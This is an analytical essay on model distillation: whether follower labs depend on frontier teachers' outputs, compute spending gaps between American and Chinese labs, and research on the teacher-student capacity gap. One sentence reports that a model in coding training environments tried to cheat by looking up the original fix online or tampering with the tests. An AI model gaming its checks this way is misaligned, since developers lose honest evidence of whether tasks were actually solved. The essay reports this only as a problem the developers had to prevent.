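Microsoft's model was competitive but trailed the Chinese models on almost every test. Anthropic has accused two of the Chinese developers, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and DeepSeek, of harvesting outputs from Claude, so a supporter of the dependence view could attribute the gap to teacher outputs. Weaker pretraining doesn't obviously explain the gap, because on tests Microsoft chose, its base model predicted held-out code, science, mathematics and question-and-answer text slightly better than Kimi K2's base model did. But Kimi K2.6 may have had further pretraining.

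Experience is another possible explanation, since this was Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model, while the Chinese labs had already released several generations. A fair test would be to train the same base model with and without a teacher's traces, then give both versions the same amount of reinforcement learning.

### Problems and human experts

Besides worked solutions, a follower needs prompts and training environments, and a teacher's reasoning traces don't solve the problems involved in building them. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part of building an SFT data set, especially prompts with environments designed for later reinforcement learning. For coding tasks, Microsoft AI started with 4.87 million software changes linked to reported issues, and after building and testing an environment for each, it had 265,617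 usable environments (5.5%). It then had to stop the model from cheating by finding the original fix online, searching the project's history for it, or tampering with the tests.

American labs buy much of this material. Interconnected names Scale, Surge, Mercor and Handshake among the companies that pay professionals to label and evaluate data for customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts also write out solutions and explain their reasoning. On this argument, frontier labs learn from human experts, and a follower that trains on the outputs of those labs' models gets some of that expertise second-hand. The follower could hire its own experts, and China has plenty of them.

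Cost is the main reason to get worked solutions from a model instead of human experts. Suppose an expert charges $100 per solution, while a model writes one in 10,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, or 25 cents. A million solutions would cost $100 million from experts and $250,000 from the model. But a lab that only needs a cold start could buy 5,000 expert solutions for $500,000, which any serious developer can afford. These would differ somewhat from the model's solutions, since people usually write up the finished argument and leave out the false starts and checks that fill a model's reasoning trace. The model being trained would have to develop those habits through reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did.

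Xu visited most of China's leading labs in 2026 and found no full-fledged industry of this kind. One team told his group that it tried Chinese data vendors but gave up because the data was poor. He expects such an industry to appear if labs need it, because the business has low margins and few barriers to entry. That seems plausible for mathematics and programming, though he doesn't estimate how long it would take.

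He also divides Chinese labs by their other sources of data. Independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have little data of their own. Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Seed, Tencent's Hunyuan and Xiaomi's MiMo belong to large technology companies and can use data from their other businesses. He thinks this explains why all three labs that Anthropic accused in February were independent, and he expects a cut-off to be a temporary setback that hurts the independents most.

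The pattern fits, but three accused labs are a small sample, and Xu concedes that the large companies may also harvest outputs without having been caught. Some kinds of company data also can't replace a teacher. ByteDance's videos may help a model that processes video, but they don't contain worked solutions to programming tasks. The large companies' ability to pay for experts and computing power may matter more than the data they already hold.

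Xu also argues, in a passage quoted by Interconnects, that if distillation is a crutch, followers that rely on it may never learn the techniques needed to take the lead. On this view, cutting off their access to it could make them stronger competitors in the long run. This assumes that they could learn those techniques if they had to.

### Domains where the first success is rare

Lambert makes an exception for labs moving into a new domain, where he thinks SFT on a frontier model's outputs is probably very useful. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems on which he says American labs are far ahead. In February, he similarly wrote in Interconnects that quickly distilling the leading model can bring massive gains in a skill for which a lab has no full training pipeline.

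Microsoft AI's method shows why such domains are difficult. The model first attempted each problem 16 times, and Microsoft AI dropped the problem if no attempt succeeded or more than 80% did. The model then attempted each remaining problem 128 times, and Microsoft AI kept only those with a success rate between 10% and 80%. A problem that the model solves once in 20 attempts would pass the second filter only about 1% of the time, and one that it solves once in 1,000 attempts would almost never pass.

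The model could therefore learn to solve hard problems only after training on easier ones had raised its success rate. This works when there are enough problems at every level of difficulty. Microsoft had more than 5 million problems in mathematics, science and related subjects. Research physics has far fewer problems with answers that a program can check, and some of those may have no easier versions to learn from.

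Terminal-Bench is a milder example. Microsoft did not train its model in environments built for that kind of command-line work, and the model trailed the Chinese models most on this benchmark, by about 20 points. Training on a teacher's traces might have closed some of that gap, but so might training in such environments.

A lab without a teacher model has other ways to get its first successes in a new domain. It can break a problem into parts that its model can solve, give the model the known answer and ask it for the steps that lead there, or hire experts such as physicists to write solutions. All of these methods take longer than collecting a frontier model's answers, and they work only if someone knows the answer or at least how to check it.

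This exception matters because frontier models pull ahead mainly in new domains. A follower that can do without a teacher in mathematics and ordinary programming may still need one to stay only a few months behind in whatever the frontier labs have just learned to do.

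## The view that computing power decides who keeps up

A follower can manage without a teacher more easily if it has enough chips to make many failed attempts. A third view is that computing power largely determines how close a lab gets to the frontier, and teacher outputs only help it get more out of that power. Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued for this view in his April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs*. He concluded that labs with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably couldn't compete with them, though he called his evidence pretty limited.

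### The size of the gap

Few labs publish what they spend on computing power. MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) had to disclose it when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI compared their figures with press reports about Anthropic. MiniMax's figures cover nine months of 2025 and Z.ai's cover six, so the table scales both up to a full year.

| Spending on computing power, 2025 ($ million) | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai |
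|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | 4,100 | 189 | 366 |
| Serving customers | 2,700 | 51 | 18 |
| Total | 6,800 | 240 | 384 |
| Anthropic's total as a multiple | – | 28 | 18 |
| Anthropic's research and training as a multiple | – | 22 | 11 |

Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as the two Chinese labs combined. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic's figures come from reported projections and the Chinese labs may have spent more later in the year. A dollar also buys less computing power in China. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without export controls.

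China's large technology companies have more money, but they trail too. Kyle Chan told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Lin Junyang, speaking as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said American labs had 10 to 100 times the computing power of Chinese labs, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The IFP put the ratio at 16. Ho's tenfold gap is therefore a cautious figure, and it is much too small for MiniMax.

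### Inventing, copying and learning from outputs

Ho considers three ways for a lab to make up for having fewer chips. It can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models, mainly by training on their outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If $R$ is the leader's computing power divided by the follower's, and $g$ is the factor by which a method stretches each side's computing power, then

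$$\text{effective deficit} = R \times \frac{g_{\text{leader}}}{g_{\text{follower}}}$$

An algorithm that doubles efficiency for everyone leaves a tenfold deficit at ten.

Having less computing power gives followers a reason to invent ways to save it. They also lose less when a risky design fails, because their training runs are smaller. But testing new ideas takes computing power too, and some inventions save more of it in larger runs. Ho gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google developed Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, so Ho thinks that if either group has an advantage in inventing, it is the leaders.

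Copying has worked before. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, academics came fairly close to reproducing it. Their version scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, and used perhaps half the computing power. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. One new idea may have made up for that tenfold gap in computing power. Ho doesn't rule out another such idea, but he doubts that followers can count on one. They need months to work out what the leader did and train a new model, and leaders can copy them too, especially when the followers publish their models.

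Research budgets give a rough idea of how much followers have saved by copying. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of each company's research and training budget went to the final runs that produced its released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A follower that already knew exactly what worked could skip nearly all of that spending and match OpenAI on about a tenth of its budget.

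Followers haven't come close to that. For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent $10.40 in total, Z.ai $8.10 and MiniMax $4.40. If copying explained the whole difference, it would have made Z.ai's budget go 1.3 times as far and MiniMax's 2.4 times as far. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo, its video model. Without Hailuo's training runs, final runs fall to about 12% of MiniMax's spending, though this is a low estimate because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

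### How much computing power distillation saves

Training on a stronger model's outputs helps only followers, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Ho thinks it can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

His first evidence is the set of Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. He compares the pretraining they needed to reach a given score with what that score would otherwise require. The saving was several-fold on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. Because the saving varies so much, these results give little indication of how much pretraining a follower would need to match a frontier model on all tasks.

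The MATH figure also overstates the teacher's contribution. In DeepSeek's comparison, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored almost as high on a subset of MATH after reinforcement learning alone as it did after distillation, so much of the gain there probably came from learning to reason at length, which the model could do without a teacher. The gap between the two methods was larger on GPQA.

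In one respect, the experiment is more relevant to outside labs than Ho suggests. DeepSeek fine-tuned the student models on written examples, whereas a note in his essay describes the experiment as distillation from R1's full probabilities. The examples came to about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining data. An outside lab could afford to collect that much text, though usually without the reasoning traces.

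Ho cites Olmo 3 as an example of a saving that holds across many abilities. He says it outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks while using a sixth as many tokens. Its developers, Ettinger and colleagues, claim only to have narrowed the gap to Qwen3 32B. In their main comparison, Olmo 3.1 scored higher on seven of the 16 ability tests and Qwen3 on nine. Qwen3 led by about 10 points on GPQA, and Olmo 3.1 led by about 31 on a test of following precise instructions.

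Pretraining takes roughly $6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$ operations, so training a model of the same size on a sixth of the tokens takes about a sixth of the computing power. Ho treats this sixfold reduction as the most that distillation could have achieved, because Olmo's developers also selected their data carefully and improved other parts of training. That is reasonable if Qwen3 32B had no teacher of its own. But Ettinger and colleagues say Alibaba distilled Qwen3 models from its largest one. If it did so for the 32B model, both Olmo and Qwen3 32B benefited from a teacher, and distillation could have reduced computing power more than sixfold compared with training without one.

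Qwen3 32B was also one of Olmo 3's teachers, so Olmo's low token count depends partly on computing power that Alibaba had already used. The token count also omits reinforcement learning, but this matters less because the extra three-week run that produced Olmo 3.1 used about 12% as much chip time as the main pretraining run.

Ho adds that OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they learned from and only slightly worse on many tests. He also cautions that student models get worse as they shrink, that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, that the leaders can keep their best models to themselves, and that followers still need to run their own reinforcement learning. "Several-fold" is a reasonable reading of this evidence, but none of the comparisons measures the saving directly.

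### What a threefold saving leaves

Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's computing power, and distillation makes the follower's power go three times as far. The follower's effective deficit is then 10/3, or about 3.3 times. The next table varies the saving from distillation and converts the remaining deficit into months, at the IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling.

| Saving that only the follower gets | Effective deficit | Lag in months |
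|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10.8 |
| 2 times | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 times | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 5 times | 2 | 3.3 |
| 10 times | 1 | 0 |

The follower can close the gap without more chips only with a tenfold saving. With a threefold saving, it would have to multiply its computing power by 3.3.

The seven-month average lag that Epoch AI found for Chinese models gives a rough check on these numbers. A more recent comparison in its *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. At the IFP's rate, a seven-month lag and a tenfold gap imply a total saving of about 2.2 times. At Astral Codex Ten's slower rates of one to two years for a tenfold advantage, the total saving is 2.6 to 5 times. That fits Ho's estimate, but the total includes copying and everything else that helps followers, so distillation alone may save less.

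The saving is also hard to apply to the whole gap, because Ho's evidence is about the cost of training a finished model, while the tenfold gap is in total computing power, most of which goes to other things. If teacher outputs cut the cost of MiniMax's final runs to a third and changed nothing else, its spending on research and training would fall by only 15%. The effective deficit would shrink to 3.3-fold only if teacher outputs made experiments cheaper as well. They probably do to some extent, since a lab with good worked examples needs fewer trial runs to find out what to train on, but nobody has measured by how much.

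The gap in computing power can also change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If a follower only tripled its own each year, the ratio between them would grow by a third annually, cancelling a threefold saving in less than four years. Ho guesses, without much confidence, that the overall gap hasn't changed much so far, which would explain the fairly steady lag in capabilities. He expects export controls to keep the lag from narrowing much in the next two or three years, and thinks it could widen as American companies build larger data centres. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said the gap may already be widening.

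Smuggling works in the other direction. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia.

### Customers and narrower products

Total computing power overstates the leaders' advantage in research, because they use much of it to serve customers. Anthropic spent 18 times as much as Z.ai overall but only 11 times as much on research and training. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. In the worked example, a leader that did the same would have only five times the research computing power of a follower that put everything into research. A threefold saving for the follower would reduce the leader's advantage to 1.7 times.

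But revenue from customers also pays for new chips. Epoch AI says Anthropic and OpenAI can add computing power faster than the world as a whole because their revenue and funding are growing rapidly. A follower with few customers has less revenue to spend on chips, so it could fall further behind next year even if it devotes nearly all its chips to research this year.

A follower may also not need to match the frontier at everything. Ho accepts that distillation saves far more for a narrow set of abilities, and Lambert likewise writes in Interconnects that its benefits are very uneven. A company selling a coding assistant can concentrate on the skills its customers use, or offer slightly worse results at a much lower price. For that business, savings on individual benchmarks could be enough, even if those benchmarks are poor measures of general ability.

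Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a similar difference between the frontier and the models below it. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted an equation of the form

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + 0.79\,\log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{remainder}$$

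where $y$ is the share of questions a model answers correctly and $C$ is its training compute. A model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. A threefold saving would take it to 59%, roughly half of the way.

Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but technique mattered much more below it. Among major developers, the compute needed for a fixed, low score fell 50-fold over the period. Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of a developer's technology, so their results are consistent with distillation helping followers a great deal without bringing them to the frontier. However, they calculate compute from parameters and training tokens, a formula designed for pretraining, and their data end before labs greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Their equation may also attribute to compute the effects of other advantages held by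 the labs that could afford the most compute.

### What a cut in access would change

If providers blocked followers completely, a follower in the worked example would lose its threefold saving. Its effective deficit would return to tenfold, and its lag would grow from about six months to eleven. The lag would stay at eleven months until the ratio of computing power changed, for example because the follower bought enough chips to make up for the lost saving.

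That setback is close to the IFP's estimate, so supporters of the dependence view could accept its size but disagree about the remedy. If frontier outputs contain solutions that a follower couldn't find for itself, more chips won't fully replace those outputs. Lambert and Xu expect a smaller or shorter setback, because followers can start training with their own models' outputs or hire experts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written at the AI company Zyphra, likewise treats the choice of model-written data as mostly a matter of cost.

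Anthropic combines the compute and dependence views. It says China's labs are limited by computing power and have stayed close by getting around export controls and distilling American models. If Ho is right, chip controls matter more, because even a follower with full access to the outputs of frontier models falls behind when its share of computing power shrinks.

Seeing which labs suffer most after losing access to frontier models might not settle the disagreement, because the independent Chinese labs, which Xu expects to be hit hardest, are short of data and also have less money for chips than Alibaba or ByteDance. A better test would be whether a lab that lost access returned to its old lag behind the leaders without adding computing power faster than they did. Xu's argument implies that it could, while Ho's implies that it would need more chips or an unusually good idea.

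## How the size difference between teacher and student limits learning

A stronger teacher produces a better student only up to a point. When the teacher is too far ahead of the student, making it stronger stops helping and eventually makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Estimates of what distillation saves leave it out, because they assume that a student learns more from a better teacher. The gap limits what a small, cheap model can learn from a frontier model, but it also means that a follower lab may lose less than expected when it loses access to the best teacher.

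### Early evidence from image classifiers

The best-known early reports concern image classifiers. According to *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Jang Hyun Cho and Bharath Hariharan found in 2019 that distillation fails when the teacher is too far ahead of the student. Busbridge and colleagues report that Cho and Hariharan reduced the problem by stopping the teacher's training early. In 2020, Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues instead proposed a teacher assistant, a network of intermediate size that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. For a ten-layer teacher and a two-layer student, for example, the assistant might have six layers.

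Both remedies deliberately give the student a less accurate teacher. An assistant loses some of the original teacher's accuracy, so adding one helps only if the student learns enough more from a teacher closer to its own size to make up for that loss.

Researchers are still developing this idea for language models. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a teacher that suits a student early in training becomes too weak as the student improves. Developers can therefore use a series of teachers, such as earlier checkpoints of the final teacher, cut-down copies of it, or smaller models from the same family.

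### A formula for the student's loss

The work on image classifiers left open how strong a teacher a developer should choose. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tried to answer that for language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss on ordinary English web text. Loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

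The researchers varied the two sides separately:

- They took six teachers with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters. At each of four computing budgets, they distilled each teacher into students of different sizes, with smaller students seeing more text.
- They fixed four students, with 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, and varied the teachers' size and training data in the same way.
- They paired ten teachers with students of five sizes, each trained on at least four different amounts of text.

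A teacher's size and training data turned out to matter only through its own loss. A small teacher with long training and a large one with short training were equally useful if their losses were the same. The fitted law is

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

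where

- $L_S$ is the student's loss after distillation and $L_T$ is the teacher's loss
- $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, not counting those that store its vocabulary, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens used for distillation
- $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on $D_S$ tokens
- $d_1$ is the ratio of $L_T$ to $\tilde{L}_S$ at which the teacher's influence changes, $f_1$ sets how sharp the change is, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ set how steep the curve is on either side
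- $A'$, $B'$, $\alpha'$, $\beta'$ and $\gamma'$ are constants that describe how the student improves with size and data.

All the constants are positive, and the researchers fitted them to the results. They calculated $\tilde{L}_S$ from a separate law for ordinary training, $L = E + (A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta})^{\gamma}$. Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the loss that no model can get below, and the other letters are fitted constants.

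The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The penalty shrinks when the student is larger or trains on more text, and grows when the teacher improves. A better teacher helps only while its own loss falls by more than the penalty rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher's loss falls from 2.6 to 2.5 and the penalty rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The student's loss then falls from 2.70 to 2.65. If the teacher's loss falls further to 2.4 and the penalty doubles to 0.30, the student's loss returns to 2.70.

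Two of the fixed students show how strong a teacher has to be before it helps. Each student saw about 20 tokens per parameter. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, ordinary training would take about $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations for the 198-million-parameter student and $4 \times 10^{20}$ for the 1.82-billion-parameter one. Training the teachers had taken between $3 \times 10^{19}$ and $10^{21}$ operations. All of them gave the small student a lower loss than ordinary training would have, but only teachers from the $10^{21}$ group did so for the large student. Training those teachers had taken about 2.5 times as much computing power as ordinary training of the large student would.

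In the experiment with ten teachers, better teachers lowered the student's loss only up to a point, after which the loss rose. The KL divergence between teacher and student grew with every improvement in the teacher, which means the student imitated its teacher less and less closely.

The law matched the measured losses to within about 1%, or 0.025 at a loss of 2.5, so it can't reliably predict which of two teachers is better when their students would have almost the same loss. The researchers had also already seen the capacity gap in their data when they chose an equation that could reproduce it, so the equation only describes the gap, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

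### Why a better teacher can do harm

Busbridge and colleagues also explain the effect with a simple mathematical model in which the target is a sum of separate parts. A larger teacher can represent more of these parts, but the total weight it can give them is limited, so each part gets less.

Suppose the target has 16 parts, each with a weight of 1. The student can represent only the first four parts, and the teacher can represent the first $m$. Each model's squared weights can add up to at most 4. A model's error is the square root of the summed squared differences between its weights and the target's.

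| Parts the teacher covers ($m$) | Teacher's weight on each | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 2.83 | 3.53 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 3.61 |

The teacher improves in every row, but the student gets worse once the teacher covers more than four parts. The student copies the teacher's reduced weights on the parts it can represent and gains nothing from the other parts.

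The researchers found the same pattern in small neural networks that solved puzzles. Each puzzle had eight numbers, one of them marked. If the marked number was 0, the answer was its position. Otherwise, the network had to find another position with the same number, which is harder. As the teacher grew, a medium-sized student improved and then got worse. This also happened when the teacher stayed the same size but trained on more data, so the teacher's size isn't the only cause. The pattern appeared only when the puzzles included both easy and hard cases.

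Frontier models probably don't get worse at arithmetic when they learn physics, so the limit on total weight shouldn't be taken literally. A plausible equivalent is that a strong teacher changes its predictions based on details in the text that a small student can't detect, so the changes look like noise to the student.

The students in these experiments learned from the teacher's full probabilities, and the text used did not test reasoning much. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for students that learn from the teacher's written outputs, but they did not test this.

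### Long reasoning traces and small students

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) directly tested training on teachers' written outputs. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on teachers' solutions to problems from a set of 7,500 competition mathematics questions. Each comparison between two teachers used only the problems that both had solved.

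One comparison was between long and short reasoning traces. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the long ones, which include reconsidered steps and changes of approach, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones. Both teachers have 32 billion parameters, so this comparison tests the effect of trace style, not teacher size. The other comparison was between teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the Qwen students' average percentage scores on five mathematics tests.

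| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. Among the Llama models, the switch came between 3 and 8 billion. For the small students, the teacher's size mattered less than the length of the traces. The 3B teacher was clearly better than the large one only for the 0.5B student. Any other advantage it had was too small to be clear, because one extra correct answer on AIME, which has 30 problems, moves the average by 0.7 points. Using long traces instead of short ones lowered the 1.5B student's average by seven points, while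 using the large teacher instead of the 3B one lowered it by less than one.

The small students often copied the form of long reasoning without being able to use it. In one example, a student trained on long traces kept repeating its thoughts and never finished. Li and colleagues also trained the 3B Qwen student on a mixture of one long trace to every four short ones. It scored 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short traces alone and 40.3 for long ones alone. Its answers averaged about 1,250 tokens, down from 3,385 with long traces alone. Mixing the large and small teachers' solutions in the same proportion raised the score to 45.8, about six points above either teacher alone. However, the researchers compared mixtures on the same five tests they used to report the results, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated.

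Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the Qwen experiments in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* and also tested the students before distillation. Most students scored higher before distillation than after it. Their developer had already trained them to solve mathematics problems, and training on a few thousand more solutions mostly made them worse. Much of the table above therefore shows which teacher lowered the student's score less.

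Another objection was that the comparison kept only the problems that both teachers had solved. This isolates the effect of how the solutions are written, but it removes a practical advantage of a stronger teacher, which can solve more and harder problems.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning tests. They trained each teacher's students on all of its correct solutions. When they compared a 14B teacher with a 72B one, distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks, and eight of those showed signs of a capacity gap. When they compared short traces with long ones, distillation helped on ten tasks, and only two showed a gap. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did as well as the other's or better. Most of that advantage came from the better teacher's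 extra correct solutions, since it largely disappeared when both teachers' students were trained on the same number.

Most of these results come from single training runs, with about 100 test questions per task, so the exact counts are unreliable. The results are still good evidence that the capacity gap is real, but that a stronger teacher's other advantages often outweigh it.

### One teacher and four sizes of student

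The Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs show how much a small model can learn when it gets far more examples, about 800,000 in this case. DeepSeek reported these percentage scores for four sizes:

| Model | AIME 2024, single answer | AIME 2024, most common of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | – | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
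| 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Shrinking the student from 32B to 1.5B parameters lowers its score by about 10 points on MATH-500 and 44 on AIME. The drop is larger on AIME partly because its problems need longer solutions, which give a small model more chances to go wrong. Suppose a MATH problem takes 10 steps and an AIME problem takes 70. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time would solve 95% of the MATH problems and 70% of the AIME problems. At 98.3% per step, it would solve 84% and 30%. These figures are close to the real scores, although real models can also notice and correct mistakes.

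The majority-vote results fit this explanation. With voting over 64 answers to each problem, the 7B and 32B models both scored 83.3%, although the 7B model was 17 points behind on single answers. It could find most of the same solutions, but less reliably. The 1.5B model also gained a lot from voting but stayed far behind.

After allowing for guessing, the 1.5B model fell further behind the 32B model on GPQA than on AIME, although the gap in points was smaller, at 28. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing alone would score 25%, and the 1.5B model beat that by only about a quarter as much as the 32B model did. On AIME, where guessing is almost useless, its score was 40% of the larger model's. GPQA requires knowledge of biology, chemistry and physics as well as reasoning, and a small model has fewer parameters in which to store that knowledge.

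The starting models also differed. DeepSeek built the 7B and 1.5B students on Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and the two larger students on general ones. This probably raised the small students' mathematics scores and may have lowered their science scores. The table also doesn't measure the capacity gap, because DeepSeek did not train the same students with a weaker teacher.

DeepSeek's 7B student had not reached the limit for its size. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a public data set of 1.2 million examples and trained another 7B Qwen model on it. In their own tests, their model scored 69.0 on AIME 2024 and 53.7 on GPQA, while DeepSeek's scored 51.3 and 33.2. Their GPQA score for DeepSeek's model is 16 points below the one DeepSeek reported, so comparing scores from different teams' tests is risky.

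### Size, style and the starting model

People use "capacity gap" for at least three different problems, which have different remedies.

A student may have too few parameters to learn what its teacher can do. The evidence for this is strongest for factual knowledge, as in the GPQA results, and for students of about a billion parameters or fewer. When size is the limit, better examples help only up to a point, and the lasting remedy is a larger student. But a small student may also do badly because it has seen too little training data. Li and colleagues' 1.5B student did badly with long traces after seeing at most 7,500 problems, while DeepSeek's 1.5B student learned to use them from a data set about a hundred times larger.

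The second problem is a mismatch of style, which can occur even when the student is large enough. When Li and colleagues looked at which tokens changed most in the student's predictions, they found mainly words such as "wait" and "but", which set the manner of reasoning. A student can spend much of its training learning that manner instead of the mathematics. Most of the remedies from 2026 address this problem by making the examples more like the student's own writing, or by choosing a teacher whose writing is already close to it:

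- *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) has the teacher and the student write the training examples together.
- *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) proposes a way to predict which teacher's traces will suit a given student.
- *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) asks each candidate teacher to restate a problem in its own words and measures how well the student predicts the first 100 tokens. Without the request to restate the problem, the student's predictions of the opening tokens did not correlate with its accuracy after training.

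The third problem is a weak starting model. Li and colleagues compared two Qwen models of the same size, 1.5B parameters, and found that the one specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than the general one. Small models that had only been pretrained also had more trouble than their instruction-tuned versions. The remedy is more or better training before distillation. This agrees with the scaling law, in which the student's training data matters as well as its size.

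In related work on image classifiers, *Discovering and Preserving Category Correlation Knowledge via Adaptive Reciprocal Knowledge Distillation* (2026) argues that the gap between teacher and student depends mainly on whether the student can represent the relationships the teacher has learned. It recommends adapting those relationships to the student instead of forcing the student to imitate the teacher more closely.

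On-policy distillation avoids part of the style problem because the student trains on its own text, but some of the gap remains. *DOPD* (2026) cites several studies that found the gap in on-policy distillation too, and says the student's predictions may need to be closer to the teacher's before training starts.

### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

If a teacher's style matters, the model with the best test scores won't always be the best teacher. Guha and colleagues tested this with a 7B student, using 31,600 examples for each version of their data. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek's R1, although it scored lower on the tests where they wanted the student to improve. They used QwQ-32B to write all 1.2 million examples in their final data set.

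*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. Its developers trained students on three models' answers to questions from the same data set. The updated R1 from May 2025, the strongest of the three, produced the best student, followed by the original R1 and then QwQ-32B. The two teams trained different students, so the best teacher may depend on the student as much as on the questions. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) finds that stronger teachers generally helped a student with 8 billion parameters, but suggests that students with 3 billion or fewer may learn more from slightly smaller teachers.

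A larger reversal appeared with coding agents. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had five models carry out the same set of tasks, then trained a separate 8B Qwen student on 10,000 recordings from each. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model and the worst teacher. Its student averaged 11.9% on three tests, while the other students averaged 16.5% to 18.6%. The best three teachers were GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, all open-weight models from Chinese companies. The differences between these three were too small to rank them with confidence.

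The capacity gap may not be the main reason Codex was a poor teacher. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, so the student probably saw what Codex did but little of why. Codex may also have finished tasks in fewer steps. Raoof and colleagues found that students learned more when trained only on recordings with at least five steps, even when the total amount of text was the same. Either explanation would make a frontier model a poor teacher whatever the student's size.

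Nathan Lambert thinks findings like these weaken the claim that followers need the latest frontier model. The findings support this view well for small models. A lab training an 8B coding agent could apparently do better with an open-weight teacher than with GPT-5.3-Codex, and no American provider can withdraw a model the lab has already downloaded.

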